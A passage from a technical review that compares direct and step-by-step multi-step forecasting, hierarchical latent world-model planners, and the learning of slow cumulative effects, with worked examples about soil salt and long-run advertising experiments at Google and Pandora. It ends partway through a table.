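The difference is (1 − a²)/N, which is close to zero when a is close to 1. For a forecast ten days ahead, the direct model's excess error is about 2.1 times the one-step model's at a = 0.9, but only 1.06 times at a = 0.99. So for a variable that changes as slowly as salt, predicting directly wastes very little data.

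Actions widen the gap again, because the direct model has to estimate separately how each day's watering affects each later day, while the one-step model only has to learn the effect of one day's watering. Other parts of the state that change faster also widen it. Somalwar and colleagues simulated two variables and predicted five steps ahead. When they raised a from 0.5 to 0.9 for one variable and left it at 0.75 for the other, the gap did not close.

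### When something is hidden

The ranking reverses if the observations are incomplete and the model treats them as complete. Suppose a field's salt level drifts towards the regional average so slowly that 99% of the difference remains after each day. The agent measures the salt with a meter, and noise accounts for 10% of the variance in its readings. If today's reading is 10 units above average, the best guess for tomorrow's reading is 0.9 × 0.99 × 10, or 8.91 units above average. The factor of 0.9 is needed because a high reading is probably high partly by chance.

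A one-step model with plenty of data learns the combined factor, 0.891, correctly. But a rollout applies this factor every day, as if each prediction were another noisy reading. After 30 days it predicts that the field's salt level will be 0.3 units above average. The correct forecast allows for the noise only once, which gives 0.9 × 0.99³⁰ × 10, or 6.7 units. More daily data would not correct this error, because 0.891 is already the best possible factor for one day.

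A direct model can learn a factor of 0.67 for day 30 and 0.891 for day 1. A one-step model trained with a multi-step loss has to use a single daily factor for both. A daily factor of 0.987 would be right for day 30 but too high for day 1, so training produces a value between 0.891 and 0.987. The ordinary one-step model uses 0.891 for every day. With unlimited data, more freedom allows lower error, which ranks the direct model first, the model trained with a multi-step loss second and the ordinary one-step model last. Somalwar and colleagues prove that this ranking holds for any partly observed system of the kind they study.

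A rollout can also overestimate how long disturbances last. In one example, the agent observes only one of the system's two variables. In the long run, disturbances in the real system shrink by 10% a step, but the one-step model learns a rate of 1%, so it predicts that they will last about ten times as long as they do.

Simulations confirmed both rankings. Somalwar and colleagues also tested a nonlinear system, predicting 5 to 25 steps ahead from 300 observations, and found the same pattern. Adding a squared variable to the state makes this system almost linear, so the test is only weak evidence about neural networks.

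They then had a controller choose actions using each model's predictions for the next 20 steps. With a hidden variable and a = 0.75, only the direct model led to a stable controller. The system settles on its own, but controllers based on the other two models made disturbances grow. With a = 0.6, the other two also led to stable controllers, though the ordinary one-step model failed on small datasets. One reason the researchers give is that long-range errors come mostly from the slowest-fading parts of the system, which also determine whether the controller is stable. Training on long predictions therefore favors models that capture those parts accurately.

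When the full state was visible, the ordinary one-step model led to better control than the same kind of model trained with a multi-step loss. Control also improved faster with the direct model than with the model trained with a multi-step loss, even though the direct model's predictions were less accurate. Lower average prediction error evidently does not guarantee better decisions.

### What economists found

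Economists have argued over the same choice since at least the 1960s. To forecast unemployment six months ahead, they can apply a one-month model six times (an iterated forecast) or fit a model of the six-month change (a direct forecast). Direct forecasts tended to look better in theory because a simple one-month model is unlikely to be exactly right.

Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested this on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. They used linear models that predicted each series from its own recent past, and imitated real forecasting by fitting each model only to data from before the forecast date. The table gives the average ratio of the direct forecast's mean squared error to the iterated forecast's, so a figure below 1 favours the direct forecast.

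| Series | Past months used | 3 months ahead | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money (35 series) | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money (35 series) | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All others (135 series) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| All others (135 series) | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

Direct forecasts of prices, wages and money were clearly more accurate than step-by-step forecasts when the models used only the last four months. These series seem to depend on a longer past, so a four-month model is missing information, like the agent with the noisy meter. When the models used twelve months, almost all of the advantage disappeared. An agent that can't see the whole state may therefore do as well by giving its one-step model a longer memory as by switching to jumps.

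At 24 months, iterated forecasts did better on average than direct ones in every row except the first, even though they take 24 steps and direct forecasts take one. This is harder to reconcile with the usual worry about compounding error. Marcellino and colleagues attribute it to the amount of data. The full 44 years contain only 22 separate two-year periods, so a direct model's estimates depend heavily on the particular sample. They also checked the later half of the forecasts, for which the models had more data, and found that direct forecasts improved slightly relative to iterated ones. Simulations by Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, also favoured iterated forecasts for small samples and long horizons, though direct forecasts could do better when the model left out part of the dynamics.

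These economic models contain no actions, have few parameters, and can't break down during a rollout the way the model of Shooter did. The economic evidence shows that a long jump can be hard to learn, but it probably understates the risk of long rollouts in a neural network.

### The crossover in robot data

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* includes a direct test with neural networks. The researchers gave both levels of HWM, their two-timescale planner, starting images from robot recordings not used to train either level. Each level then predicted the latent state up to two seconds ahead. The lower-level model took as many as 16 steps, while the upper-level model took one.

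In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the lower-level model was more accurate up to one second (about eight steps), while the upper-level model's single jump was more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds (about twelve steps). The lower-level model was harder to beat because it had been trained partly on its own rollouts to limit compounding error. The jump may have been less accurate at short range because the upper level receives a compressed code instead of the arm's actual movements, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

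This is good evidence that a break-even point exists in one real dataset, where it came after only about ten steps, but little evidence of where it would fall elsewhere. The test also stopped at two seconds. To predict much further, the upper level would also have to feed its own predictions back in, so its errors would compound too, though over fewer steps. The score was the average difference across the whole latent state, so a model could score better overall while getting worse at predicting one slow variable.

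### Errors that accumulate during training

A model that predicts 300 days ahead in one step may still have learned to do so by bootstrapping from a long chain of its own shorter forecasts. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) measures how much error such a chain adds when learning value functions, and leaves world models to future work.

Park and colleagues' simplest test was a combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a fixed order. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the end. They trained two versions of DQN, a standard method that learns the value of each action with a neural network. The ordinary version trains on one real reward plus its own estimate of the next state's value. The 64-step version trains on 64 real rewards plus its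 own estimate of the value 64 steps later. The correct values are the same for both, but in the longest lock, information about the goal has to pass through about 4,096 estimates in the ordinary version and about 64 in the 64-step version.

Park and colleagues measured two errors. The gap between the network's estimate and its training target, which a developer can always check, was similar for both versions. The gap between the estimate and the true value was much larger for the ordinary version, and it grew with distance from the end of the lock. A network can therefore match its targets closely and still be badly wrong if the targets are wrong. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower-changing targets helped little or not at all.

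The larger experiments used four very hard simulated robot tasks, including moving eight cubes and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The researchers generated up to a billion recorded steps for each task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all of them failed completely on the eight cubes. Making one method's network 35 times larger, at 591 million parameters, did not fix this. Training the same method on several real rewards at a time, with the same network size, substantially improved its results on many of the tasks.

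Shortening the chain of value estimates helped, and so did using intermediate goals. On the eight cubes, the agent needed a policy that first picks an intermediate goal and then moves towards it. A version of this policy that only imitated the recordings, with no value function, did better than plain imitation. SHARSA, the method Park and colleagues designed, combines intermediate goals with a shorter chain of estimates. It was the only approach to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them all. Park and colleagues describe its two levels as reducing accumulated error without removing the cause.

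Suppose each round of bootstrapping adds 0.02 units of error to the field's salt forecast, always in the same direction. A 300-day forecast that learns from single days goes through about 300 rounds and could be off by 6 units, as much as a daily rollout. If it learned from real 30-day stretches, it would go through ten rounds and be off by 0.2 units, provided a round adds no more error for a month than for a day. Temporal Difference Flows makes each round less noisy, but its long forecasts still depend on a chain of these rounds.

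A drawback of using longer real stretches is that the recorded actions have to match the behaviour the agent is predicting. SHARSA relies on the recordings being close to optimal over short stretches. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes this dependence and argues that researchers have not looked closely enough at what shortening the horizon does by itself, whatever the algorithm. If a farmer chose between heavy and light watering by a coin flip each morning, the chance that any given 30-day stretch was all heavy watering would be about one in a billion. To forecast the effect of constant heavy watering from that record, the agent would have to learn from single days.

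## Whether planning with coarse models is reliable

A model that accurately predicts recorded months can still lead to poor plans. A planner searches for the plan with the best predicted result, which favours plans whose results the model overestimates, whereas the people in the recordings chose their plans in other ways.

### How search finds the model's mistakes

Suppose an agent compares plans for the field that would all produce the same growth, and the model's errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 unit. For a plan picked at random, the prediction is right on average. But the agent picks the plan with the highest prediction, and that prediction is too high by an average of about 1.5 units with 10 plans, 3.2 with 1,000 and 4.3 with 60,000.

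Plans usually differ in real value too, so the winner may deserve part of its lead. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true values and σ that of the errors. If both follow bell curves and the model rates a plan A units above average, the expected error in that rating is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,A$$

Half of the predicted advantage is false when prediction errors vary as much as true values, but only about 1% is false when the standard deviation of the errors is a tenth of that of the true values.

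A real search can do worse, because it draws new candidate plans near the best ones so far. If the model overrates one kind of plan, the search moves further towards that kind. Such plans may be unlike anything in the recordings, in which case a test on recorded data would not detect the error.

Planners that search over macro-actions are especially vulnerable to errors in the model's predictions. A basic action has known physical limits, but a macro-action is a code learned by a network, and some codes may not match any possible sequence of basic actions. The upper-level model still makes predictions for those codes. When planning how to water a field, for example, the planner might find a code for which the model predicts damp soil and falling salt, even though no watering schedule matches it.

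### A second level for LeWorldModel

Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found this problem when they added an upper level to LeWorldModel, a compact latent model whose flat planner searches over basic actions. They kept the original 18 million parameters fixed and trained 12.5 million new ones. The design follows HWM, the two-level planner tested on a robot arm. The first state the upper planner predicts becomes the original planner's subgoal. Each macro-action is a code of 32 numbers.

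The main test was Push-T, the block-pushing task, with the start and goal 25, 50 or 75 steps apart in a recording. With an unrestricted search, adding the new level made the planner worse, and success at 50 steps fell from 52.7% to 38.7%.

To find the cause, Caselli and colleagues replaced the predicted subgoals with real later states from the recordings. Success at 50 steps rose to 73.3%, so the lower planner could follow good subgoals. They also measured the upper model's squared error over two jumps. With macro-actions from the recordings, the error rose from 0.081 after one jump to 0.216 after two, but with macro-actions chosen by the search, it fell from 0.347 to 0.011.

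The search had found plans that seemed to end almost exactly on target but passed through a very different intermediate state. When Caselli and colleagues turned the chosen subgoals into pictures, the pictures were blurry and did not match positions the agent could reach, which suggests that the plans were not following another valid route.

To fix this, they restricted the search. They encoded action sequences from the training recordings into a bank of macro-actions, and each candidate plan was an entry from the bank plus a small adjustment. They also tried running the upper search only once, at the start, and keeping its list of subgoals while the lower planner continued to replan.

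| Planner on Push-T | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Two levels, free search, subgoals replanned | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Two levels, free search, subgoals fixed at the start | 90.7% | 42.0% | 15.3% |
| Two levels, restricted search, subgoals replanned | 88.7% | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| Two levels, restricted search, subgoals fixed at the start | 70.7% | 64.0% | 22.0% |

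Caselli and colleagues report gains over the flat planner of 11.3 percentage points at 50 steps and 14.7 percentage points at 75 steps, each with a different version of their planner. At 50 steps, their planner beat the flat one only when it both restricted the search and kept its subgoals fixed. At 75 steps, replanning the subgoals worked better.

Some of the two-level planner's gain may come from extra tuning and computation. Each success rate is an average over three random seeds, normally with 50 episodes each, but Caselli and colleagues report only the best of the settings they tried. At the two longer distances, they list three settings for the flat planner and eight for each kind of two-level search. Picking the highest score favours the planner with more attempts, for the same reason that search favours overrated plans. The flat planner also examined only 9,000 candidates each time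 it planned, while the two-level planner's two searches together examined 87,000 at 50 steps and 108,000 at 75.

Restricting the search can also exclude good plans. In a cube task at 75 steps, the flat planner succeeded 53.3% of the time. The best two-level planners, which looked one macro-action ahead, succeeded 66.7% of the time with a free search and 69.3% with a restricted one. When the upper level looked two macro-actions ahead, restricting the search lowered success from 58.7% to 42.7%.

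HWM did much better on Push-T, with 61% success at 75 steps, but its model was larger and its search was already limited. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the planner keeps each number in a macro-action between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of recent training values. This limit is looser than a bank of real examples, because each number can fall within its range while the combination matches no real movement. Neither study shows how much of the difference in success comes from this limit and how much from model size.

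### Subgoals that the lower level cannot reach

A macro-action taken from a real recording can still produce a subgoal that the agent can't reach. The upper model predicts the state that the macro-action's movements lead to, but the lower planner receives only that state and has to work out its own movements to reach it. If the recorded movements included a detour, the lower planner may get stuck, as the flat planner did in HWM's cup test.

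*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* distinguishes plans that would not work from sound plans with subgoals that the lower planner can't reach. It suggests giving the upper search feedback from the lower planner. The agent could then reject a subgoal if the lower planner found no route to it, though this would require more searching.

Suppose the field's monthly model learned from several farms, some with underground drains that remove salt, but its input does not show which farms have drains. On a field without drains, the monthly planner might choose damp topsoil and 3 units less salt as its subgoal. The daily planner can achieve only the damp topsoil, and the watering adds 3 units of salt. The monthly planner then starts from the higher salt level and may choose the same kind of subgoal again. If this continued, the salt would rise every month even though each plan predicted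 a decrease.

Training both levels at once can also be unstable, as it was for AgentOWL, because the result of pursuing a subgoal changes as the lower agent improves. *Exploring the limits of hierarchical world models in reinforcement learning* (Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott, 2024) avoided this by training the upper model on fixed-length stretches of recorded experience. Each stretch supplies an average reward, a code for the actions and a final state. But the upper model then learns nothing directly about which subgoals the lower agent can reach.

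Schiewer and colleagues' two-level system could make decisions at both levels, but it did not earn more reward than standard methods. They identify a central obstacle, which is that the agent exploits the upper model's errors. With a single level, the problem often corrects itself, because the agent tries the behaviour that the model overrates, gets a poor result and retrains the model on it. This correction can fail at an upper level, because the upper agent chooses a code but the lower agent pursues the subgoal with its own actions, which may have a different code. The model then learns from the actions that occurred and may keep its mistaken prediction for the chosen code.

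Restricting the planner to a fixed list of macro-actions can rule out meaningless codes. Schiewer and colleagues found that this generally performed poorly, perhaps because a short list loses too much detail. Caselli and colleagues found that a list of 128 codes raised success on the longest Push-T task from 20% to 34%, but a list of 16 did not help.

### Whether the gains come from longer steps

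Even when a hierarchy helps, temporal abstraction may not be the reason. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied agents without world models on four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walked through mazes or pushed blocks. Hierarchical agents, which chose a new goal or skill every ten steps, did well, while flat agents made almost no progress.

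Nachum and colleagues then trained a flat agent, taking 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience. When the flat agent's value estimates also used several real rewards at a time, it performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. The hierarchy had mainly helped the agent find useful experience.

They also designed two ways for flat agents to explore without help. One method alternated between an agent that sought reward and one that walked to random places. The other switched at random among five reward-seeking agents. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Both usually worked better when an agent stayed in control for several steps, so acting over longer stretches helped mainly with exploration.

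This explanation can't account for the gains of HWM or the two-level LeWorldModel, which learn from fixed recordings and don't explore. For these planners, the rival explanation is that subgoals make the search easier. HWM's results on its hardest mazes suggest that jump length matters too. Success was 50% with jumps of 6 steps and 78% with jumps of 12. With the shorter jumps, HWM did no better than a flat model, which reached 63% in a separate comparison. But longer jumps both reduce the number of predictions and shorten the search, and this test doesn't separate the two effects.

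*MHWA* (2026) argues that hierarchies often disappoint because their parts interfere with each other. The meaning of an upper-level decision can shift as the lower level learns, and a single lower-level network may have to handle many different kinds of situation. The paper hypothesises that temporal abstraction can reduce compounding error if the design addresses both problems. Its model, built for Atari games, blocks the lower level's training signal from reaching the main upper-level network and divides the lower level's work among specialised sub-networks.

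On 14 games, the model scored 0.884, compared with 0.529 for a flat model of similar size, where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The researchers then removed parts from a smaller version and tested it on six games:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete model | 0.564 |
| Training signal not blocked | 0.533 |
| No upper level | 0.445 |
| Signal not blocked, and no separate prediction task for the upper level | 0.387 |
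| Upper level does not skip ahead | 0.214 |

With the signal unblocked, the model still beat the version with no upper level, so these scores don't show that a hierarchy helps only if interference is removed. But a badly trained upper level can be worse than none, as the last two rows show. Replacing the specialised sub-networks with one ordinary network gave a score of 0.450. The ablation table has no version that lacks both the sub-networks and the upper level, so it can't show whether an upper level would help an ordinary network. Each score comes from 16 episodes per game, so small differences such as 0.564 against 0.533 may be chance.

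The version that doesn't skip ahead also provides little evidence about long-range prediction. The upper level skips four tokens at a time, and each frame of the game takes 36 tokens, plus one for the action, so a skip usually stays within a single frame.

### Replanning, restricted search and uncertainty

Frequent replanning helps when the model's errors vary from plan to plan, but if the model always overestimates how well one kind of plan will work, the agent may choose that kind every time it replans. Replanning can also interrupt a plan before it has had time to work. At 50 steps on Push-T, the flat LeWorldModel planner succeeded 52.7% of the time when it carried out five blocks of actions before replanning, and 36.0% when it replanned after every block.

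Restricting the search to familiar macro-actions guards against plans that the model overrates because they are unusual, but it doesn't correct the model's errors about ordinary plans. For example, if a monthly crop model hasn't learned that watering adds salt to the soil, limiting the agent to watering schedules that farmers have used won't protect the crop from salt damage.

An agent can also use an ensemble of models and lower the scores of plans on which they disagree, which should penalise many unfamiliar macro-actions. Averaging the models' predictions also helps. In the example with 1,000 equally good plans, averaging five models with independent errors would cut the expected overestimate from 3.2 units to 1.4. But the search would still favour plans that all five models overrate. Neither HWM nor the two-level LeWorldModel scores plans this way, so their results don't show how much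 it would help.

Replanning can't help if the agent discovers the model's error only after the harm is irreversible. Suppose the monthly model wrongly predicts that one long soaking will wash 10 units of salt out of the soil. The agent might water heavily for nine months, expecting a soaking at the end to bring the salt down from 27 units to 17. It measures the salt correctly every month, but the measurements can't reveal the error because the agent hasn't tried a soaking. When it does, the soaking adds 3 units and the crop dies. If the agent had tried one in the second month, it would have discovered the mistake while the crop could still survive.

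The agent could instead keep the predicted salt well below 30 units. The safety margin would have to cover the model's error on the plans the search selects, and that error can be several times its typical error on recorded months.

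## Whether coarse models can learn effects that build up slowly

Keeping the predicted salt well below 30 units protects the crop only if the model has learned that heavy watering adds salt. To learn a slow effect like this, a coarse model needs a state that can represent the effect, data that reveal it, and forecasts that stay accurate for actions that haven't been tried.

The state has to include the quantity that accumulates. If nothing measures the salt, the state needs a running total of past watering. Many models instead keep a fading average, in which older observations count less and less. Suppose the average keeps 90% of its value each day and takes the other 10% from that day's watering. After 50 days of heavy watering, the average is over 99% of the way to its maximum and hardly changes again, while the salt keeps rising from 5 units to 30.

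The training data have to show the long-run effect. A record that ends on day 150 shows the salt rising but stops before the salt kills any crops. And if every field in the record was heavily watered, the model can't learn what the watering contributed.

The forecast also has to be accurate for actions unlike those in the record, since a planner will consider watering schedules that no farmer has tried. If farmers watered heavily only in hot years, a model could attribute the salt to the heat instead of the watering. The climate emulator ACE2 had a similar problem separating the effects of carbon dioxide from those of ocean temperature.

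### A small drift in a noisy sensor

Suppose the farmer measures salt with a sensor whose readings have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The difference between two readings contains two such errors, so its noise has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 units. One day of heavy watering adds 0.1 units of salt, which is 0.07 times that noise and too small to detect. Thirty days add 3 units, which is 2.1 times the noise and fairly easy to detect.

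This seems to favour the monthly model, but the thirty daily changes contain the same information. With yᵢ for the reading on day i, their average is

$$\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}(y_i-y_{i-1})=\frac{y_{30}-y_0}{30}$$

Every reading between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The noise in the average is 1.41/30, or 0.047 units, and the daily drift of 0.1 units is again 2.1 times as large.

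Learning the drift reduces a monthly model's loss much more than a daily model's. Suppose each model predicts the change from one reading to another, and its loss is the squared error. A daily model that predicts no change has an average loss of 2.01, and one that predicts the drift correctly has an average loss of 2, which is 0.5% lower. For a monthly model, predicting the drift correctly lowers the average loss from 11 to 2, or by 82%.

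Training can easily miss an improvement of 0.5%. For example, a developer might add a penalty of 0.2 times the size of the predicted change, to discourage the model from fitting noise. The daily model's best prediction is then exactly zero, and the monthly model's is 2.9 units. Over 300 days of heavy watering, the daily model predicts no new salt and the monthly model predicts 29 units. A smaller penalty would let the daily model learn the drift, but the developer would have to know that such a small drift mattered.

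In a longer record, training on monthly changes can also make better use of the readings. The average of 300 daily changes depends only on the first and last readings, and the drift is 21 times the noise in that average. Averaging the record's 271 overlapping 30-day changes is equivalent to comparing the last 30 readings with the first 30, which raises the ratio of drift to noise to 105. Fitting a straight line through all 301 readings would raise it further, to about 151. The improvement comes from information in the daily readings that a simple average of daily changes discards.

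This advantage exists because the randomness is in the sensor. If the sensor were perfect and the salt level rose or fell by a random amount each day on top of the drift, the first and last readings would be enough to estimate the drift as well as the full record could. Averaging also can't remove an error that grows steadily. If a sensor reads 0.1 units higher each day because it is getting dirty, its readings look the same as those from a field that is getting saltier.

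The watering schedule matters as much as the sensor. If a farmer flipped a coin every morning to choose heavy or light watering for each of two plots, their salt levels would typically differ by about 0.4 units after a month. If one plot always got heavy watering and the other always got light, they would differ by 3 units. Frequent random switching is good for learning an action's immediate effect, but it largely hides the effect of repeating that action.

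### Forecasts on a robot and in a water-treatment plant

General value functions, which forecast the discounted total of a chosen signal, have worked well on real sensors over short periods. In *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011), a wheeled robot learned 2,160 of these functions at once while following the walls of a pen. The forecasts covered all 53 sensors and 487 features computed from them, at timescales of about 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds. The robot collected data for 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the forecasts made most of their improvement in the first half hour.

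A bright lamp stood at one edge of the pen. After two and a half hours, the 8-second forecast for a light sensor rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before it moved away. By the end of the run, the forecast was almost as accurate as the best possible forecast from the same features, which Modayil and colleagues calculated afterwards from the whole record.

The same robot's motors heated up slowly as it drove, and about every 14 minutes they shut down to cool. The robot had sensors for motor temperature, so its state included the heat that was building up. But in an 8-second forecast, an event 14 minutes away has a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁶. When the robot stopped beside the lamp to cool its motors, the light forecasts became poor for a while.

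A drinking-water plant has slower variables and more of them. *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studies a plant where chemicals make the dirt in river water clump together and a filter then removes it. Changing the chemical dose alters the pressure on the filter within 30 minutes, but too high a dose can make the filter less efficient over months. Dirt on the sensors takes weeks to affect the readings.

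The plant's 480 sensors each give a reading every second. Janjua and colleagues gave a neural network the 185 readings that vary, a fading average of each, and the plant's operating mode. They trained it on four days of data and tested it on the fifth, with a horizon of about 100 seconds. The network's forecasts of filter pressure closely followed the true discounted totals. It also predicted an early-morning maintenance clean, though not the exact shape of the pressure change.

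On five sensors, these forecasts of discounted totals had a lower error, relative to how much the target varied, than forecasts of the single reading 100 seconds ahead. This is weak evidence for using discounted totals, because a total is smoother than a single reading and so easier to predict. Janjua and colleagues caution that the two errors are not directly comparable.

Their longest forecasts reached about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. For these they trained on 23 days of November data, used another week to choose settings, and tested on the first week of December. A network that stayed fixed and one that kept learning both started far from the true values, but only the one that kept learning closed the gap.

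Continued learning kept the model's short forecasts accurate as the plant changed, but the model did not predict the change itself. An agent in the field that updated its model daily could correctly predict the next day's growth each day for 299 days and still not learn the effect of salt until the crop died.

In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make much longer predictions for a water-treatment plant in Alberta. They wanted to use a model instead of the plant itself to choose settings for a prediction agent, such as its learning rate. They ran each model for 30,000 steps, or a little over eight hours of plant time.

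The two neural networks, both trained to predict one step ahead, tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps on most sensors. Coblin and colleagues also tried training one of them on targets several steps ahead, but its rollouts were better with one-step training.

A nearest-neighbour model did better. It finds the recorded moments most similar to the present one and uses what followed them as its prediction. Its rollouts of filter pressure looked realistic because every predicted state comes from the record. For the same reason, it can't predict a buildup beyond the highest recorded level. If such a model learned from the field's first 150 days, it would never predict more than 15 units of salt, however long it ran.

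A longer record did not reliably improve predictions. Coblin and colleagues compared a nearest-neighbour model built from one week of data with one built from a year. They scored rollouts against real sequences that began a week, a month and three months after the training data ended, using a measure that tolerates differences in timing. The one-year model was closer to the real sequences on water temperature, the one-week model was closer on cloudiness, and the results for filter pressure were mixed.

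They also tested whether such a model could help choose a learning rate for an agent that had already trained on older data. The slowest learners did worse the further the test period was from the training data, because the plant had changed more. The model reflected that conditions would shift, but not how they would shift in a particular month. Starting the rollouts from states like those of the test month made little difference.

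None of these tests involved choosing between actions. The robot followed a fixed rule except for 5% of its moves, which were random, and the agents at the plant only watched. Their forecasts assume that the robot and the plant's operators keep behaving as they did, so the tests give no reason to trust a forecast for a new chemical dose.

### Advertising experiments that ran for months

Online companies can test a change on millions of people, but many of their experiments are short. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) point out in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the effect during an experiment does not always predict the effect after users have adjusted. For example, people who keep seeing poor advertisements may learn to ignore advertisements in general.

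Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they measured such learning in Google's search results. The learned effect is often much smaller than the immediate effect of changing the ads, so even small variations in the immediate effect, caused by the season or other updates to the system, can hide it. They found it basically impossible to correct for these variations with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

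For up to several months, one group of browsers received the changed ads and another received the usual ones. Then both groups received the same ads, so any remaining difference had to come from the ads they had received earlier. The farming equivalent would be to water one plot more heavily than another for three months, then water both lightly and compare the crops.

This method gives no result until the treatment ends. To track learning during the treatment, Hohnhold and colleagues also picked a new group of browsers each day from a large pool that otherwise received the usual ads. That day's group saw the same changed ads as the long-running group, but only the long-running group had a history of seeing them. The difference between the two groups was the effect that had built up so far.

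They plotted this gap for ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. Curves of the following form fitted reasonably well, with the same rate k for all ten changes:

$$U(t)=U_\infty\left(1-e^{-kt}\right)$$

Here U(t) is the learned effect after time t and U_∞ is its final size. If k is already known, the final effect can be estimated from an early measurement. For instance, if a third of the effect appears in the first month, the estimate of the final effect is three times the first month's value, and its noise is also three times as large. This works because the effect levels off. Salt in the field keeps building up, and a curve fitted to the crop's early growth would not predict the failure on day 300.

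Google used the results to change how it ranks ads in 2011, so that the ranking accounts for their long-run effect, and later to cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, though this is Google's own account.

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer experiment by the music service Pandora, which divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups and kept each group at a fixed level of advertising for 21 months. The highest level was more than twice the lowest. According to an abstract of the study from the Toulouse School of Economics (2019), listeners were three times as sensitive to the amount of advertising as a month-long experiment would have suggested.

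Two effects of the same action can also develop at different speeds. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports an experiment with more than seven million Pandora users over 18 months. The effect of ads on subscriptions settled in less than six months, but the effect on listening took more than a year to settle. After six months, someone who checked only subscriptions could have wrongly concluded that users had finished adjusting.

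The size of these responses may not carry over to other services. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users browser extensions that changed the ads they saw. Hiding 82% of the ads increased time on the platform by only 6%. This result is compatible with Pandora's because Facebook's ads don't interrupt a song, but it is a reason not to use Pandora's multiplier for other services.

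A long experiment can also detect the combined effect of many changes that are each too small to detect alone. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of tests a day and keep a holdout group that receives none of the changes. Comparing everyone else with this group shows the cumulative effect. Suppose a farmer makes ten small changes, each of which adds 0.01 units of salt a day. After a month, each has added 0.3 units, about a fifth of the noise in a difference of two readings, but together they have added as much salt as heavy watering. Comparing the field with a plot that kept the original routine would reveal this total.

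### Predicting the long run from early measurements

Few developers can wait 21 months to evaluate every change. In 2019, the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a shortcut called the surrogate index, which combines several early measurements into a prediction of the long-run outcome.

The first step uses old records that contain both the early measurements S and the final outcome Y. From these, the analyst learns the average outcome for each combination of early measurements and starting conditions X:

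$$h(s,x)=\mathbb{E}\left[Y\mid S=s,\;X=x\right]$$

The analyst then runs a short randomised experiment and calculates h for each participant. The estimated long-run effect is the average h among those who received the new treatment minus the average among those who did not.

The key assumption is that the treatment affects the final outcome, Y, only through the early measurements, S. Once S and X are known, knowing who was treated must not improve the prediction of Y. The relationship between S, X and Y in the old records must also hold in the new experiment.

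In the field example, an index based on early growth can be badly wrong. Suppose the old records come from lightly watered fields, where a crop that grew 1% more in its first month also grew 1% more over 600 days. Heavy watering raises the first month's growth by 5.2%, so the index predicts a 5.2% gain over 600 days, but the crop dies on day 300 and total growth is 47% lower. Heavy watering affects total growth through the salt, which the index leaves out.

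Including salt among the early measurements helps if the old records include salty fields. But it isn't enough if the heavy watering continues after the first month, because the later watering adds salt after those measurements are taken. The index would then estimate the effect of one month of heavy watering followed by whatever farmers in the old records usually did. The assumption in effect requires the early measurements to be a complete state, which an option model also needs when it joins one month to the next.

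Athey and her colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment in California whose long-run results were already known. They found that employment rates from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years. This is encouraging, but early employment is closely related to later employment, and in this case the early effect was a good guide to the later one.

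Pandora's listeners are a harder case. Their early listening is also closely related to their later listening, yet their response to ads in the first month was only about a third of the eventual response. An index trained on ordinary differences between listeners could miss this growth. Someone who listens less in the first month because of a holiday will probably come back, but the effect of ads may keep growing.

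Google's predictive models had a similar purpose, with mixed results. Models based on ad quality predicted users' long-run response to a fairly wide class of changes in the ad system, but the effects of changes to page design were much harder to predict. Each training example was a study that usually lasted about three months, so there were very few examples. Hohnhold and colleagues preferred simple models that people could interpret. They also warned that the usual practice of testing a model on examples left out of its training can seriously overstate accuracy when several examples come from similar changes.

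### How many long periods a record contains

The number of separate periods of a given length in a record roughly indicates how much a model can learn from the record about an effect of that length. The table shows the length of each record divided by the length of the forecast or slow effect. The row for filter damage assumes the damage takes three months to appear.

| Forecast or effect | Its length | Length of the record | Separate periods |
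|---|---|---|---|
| Upper level of HWM's robot arm | up to 4 seconds | 130 hours | at least 117,000 |
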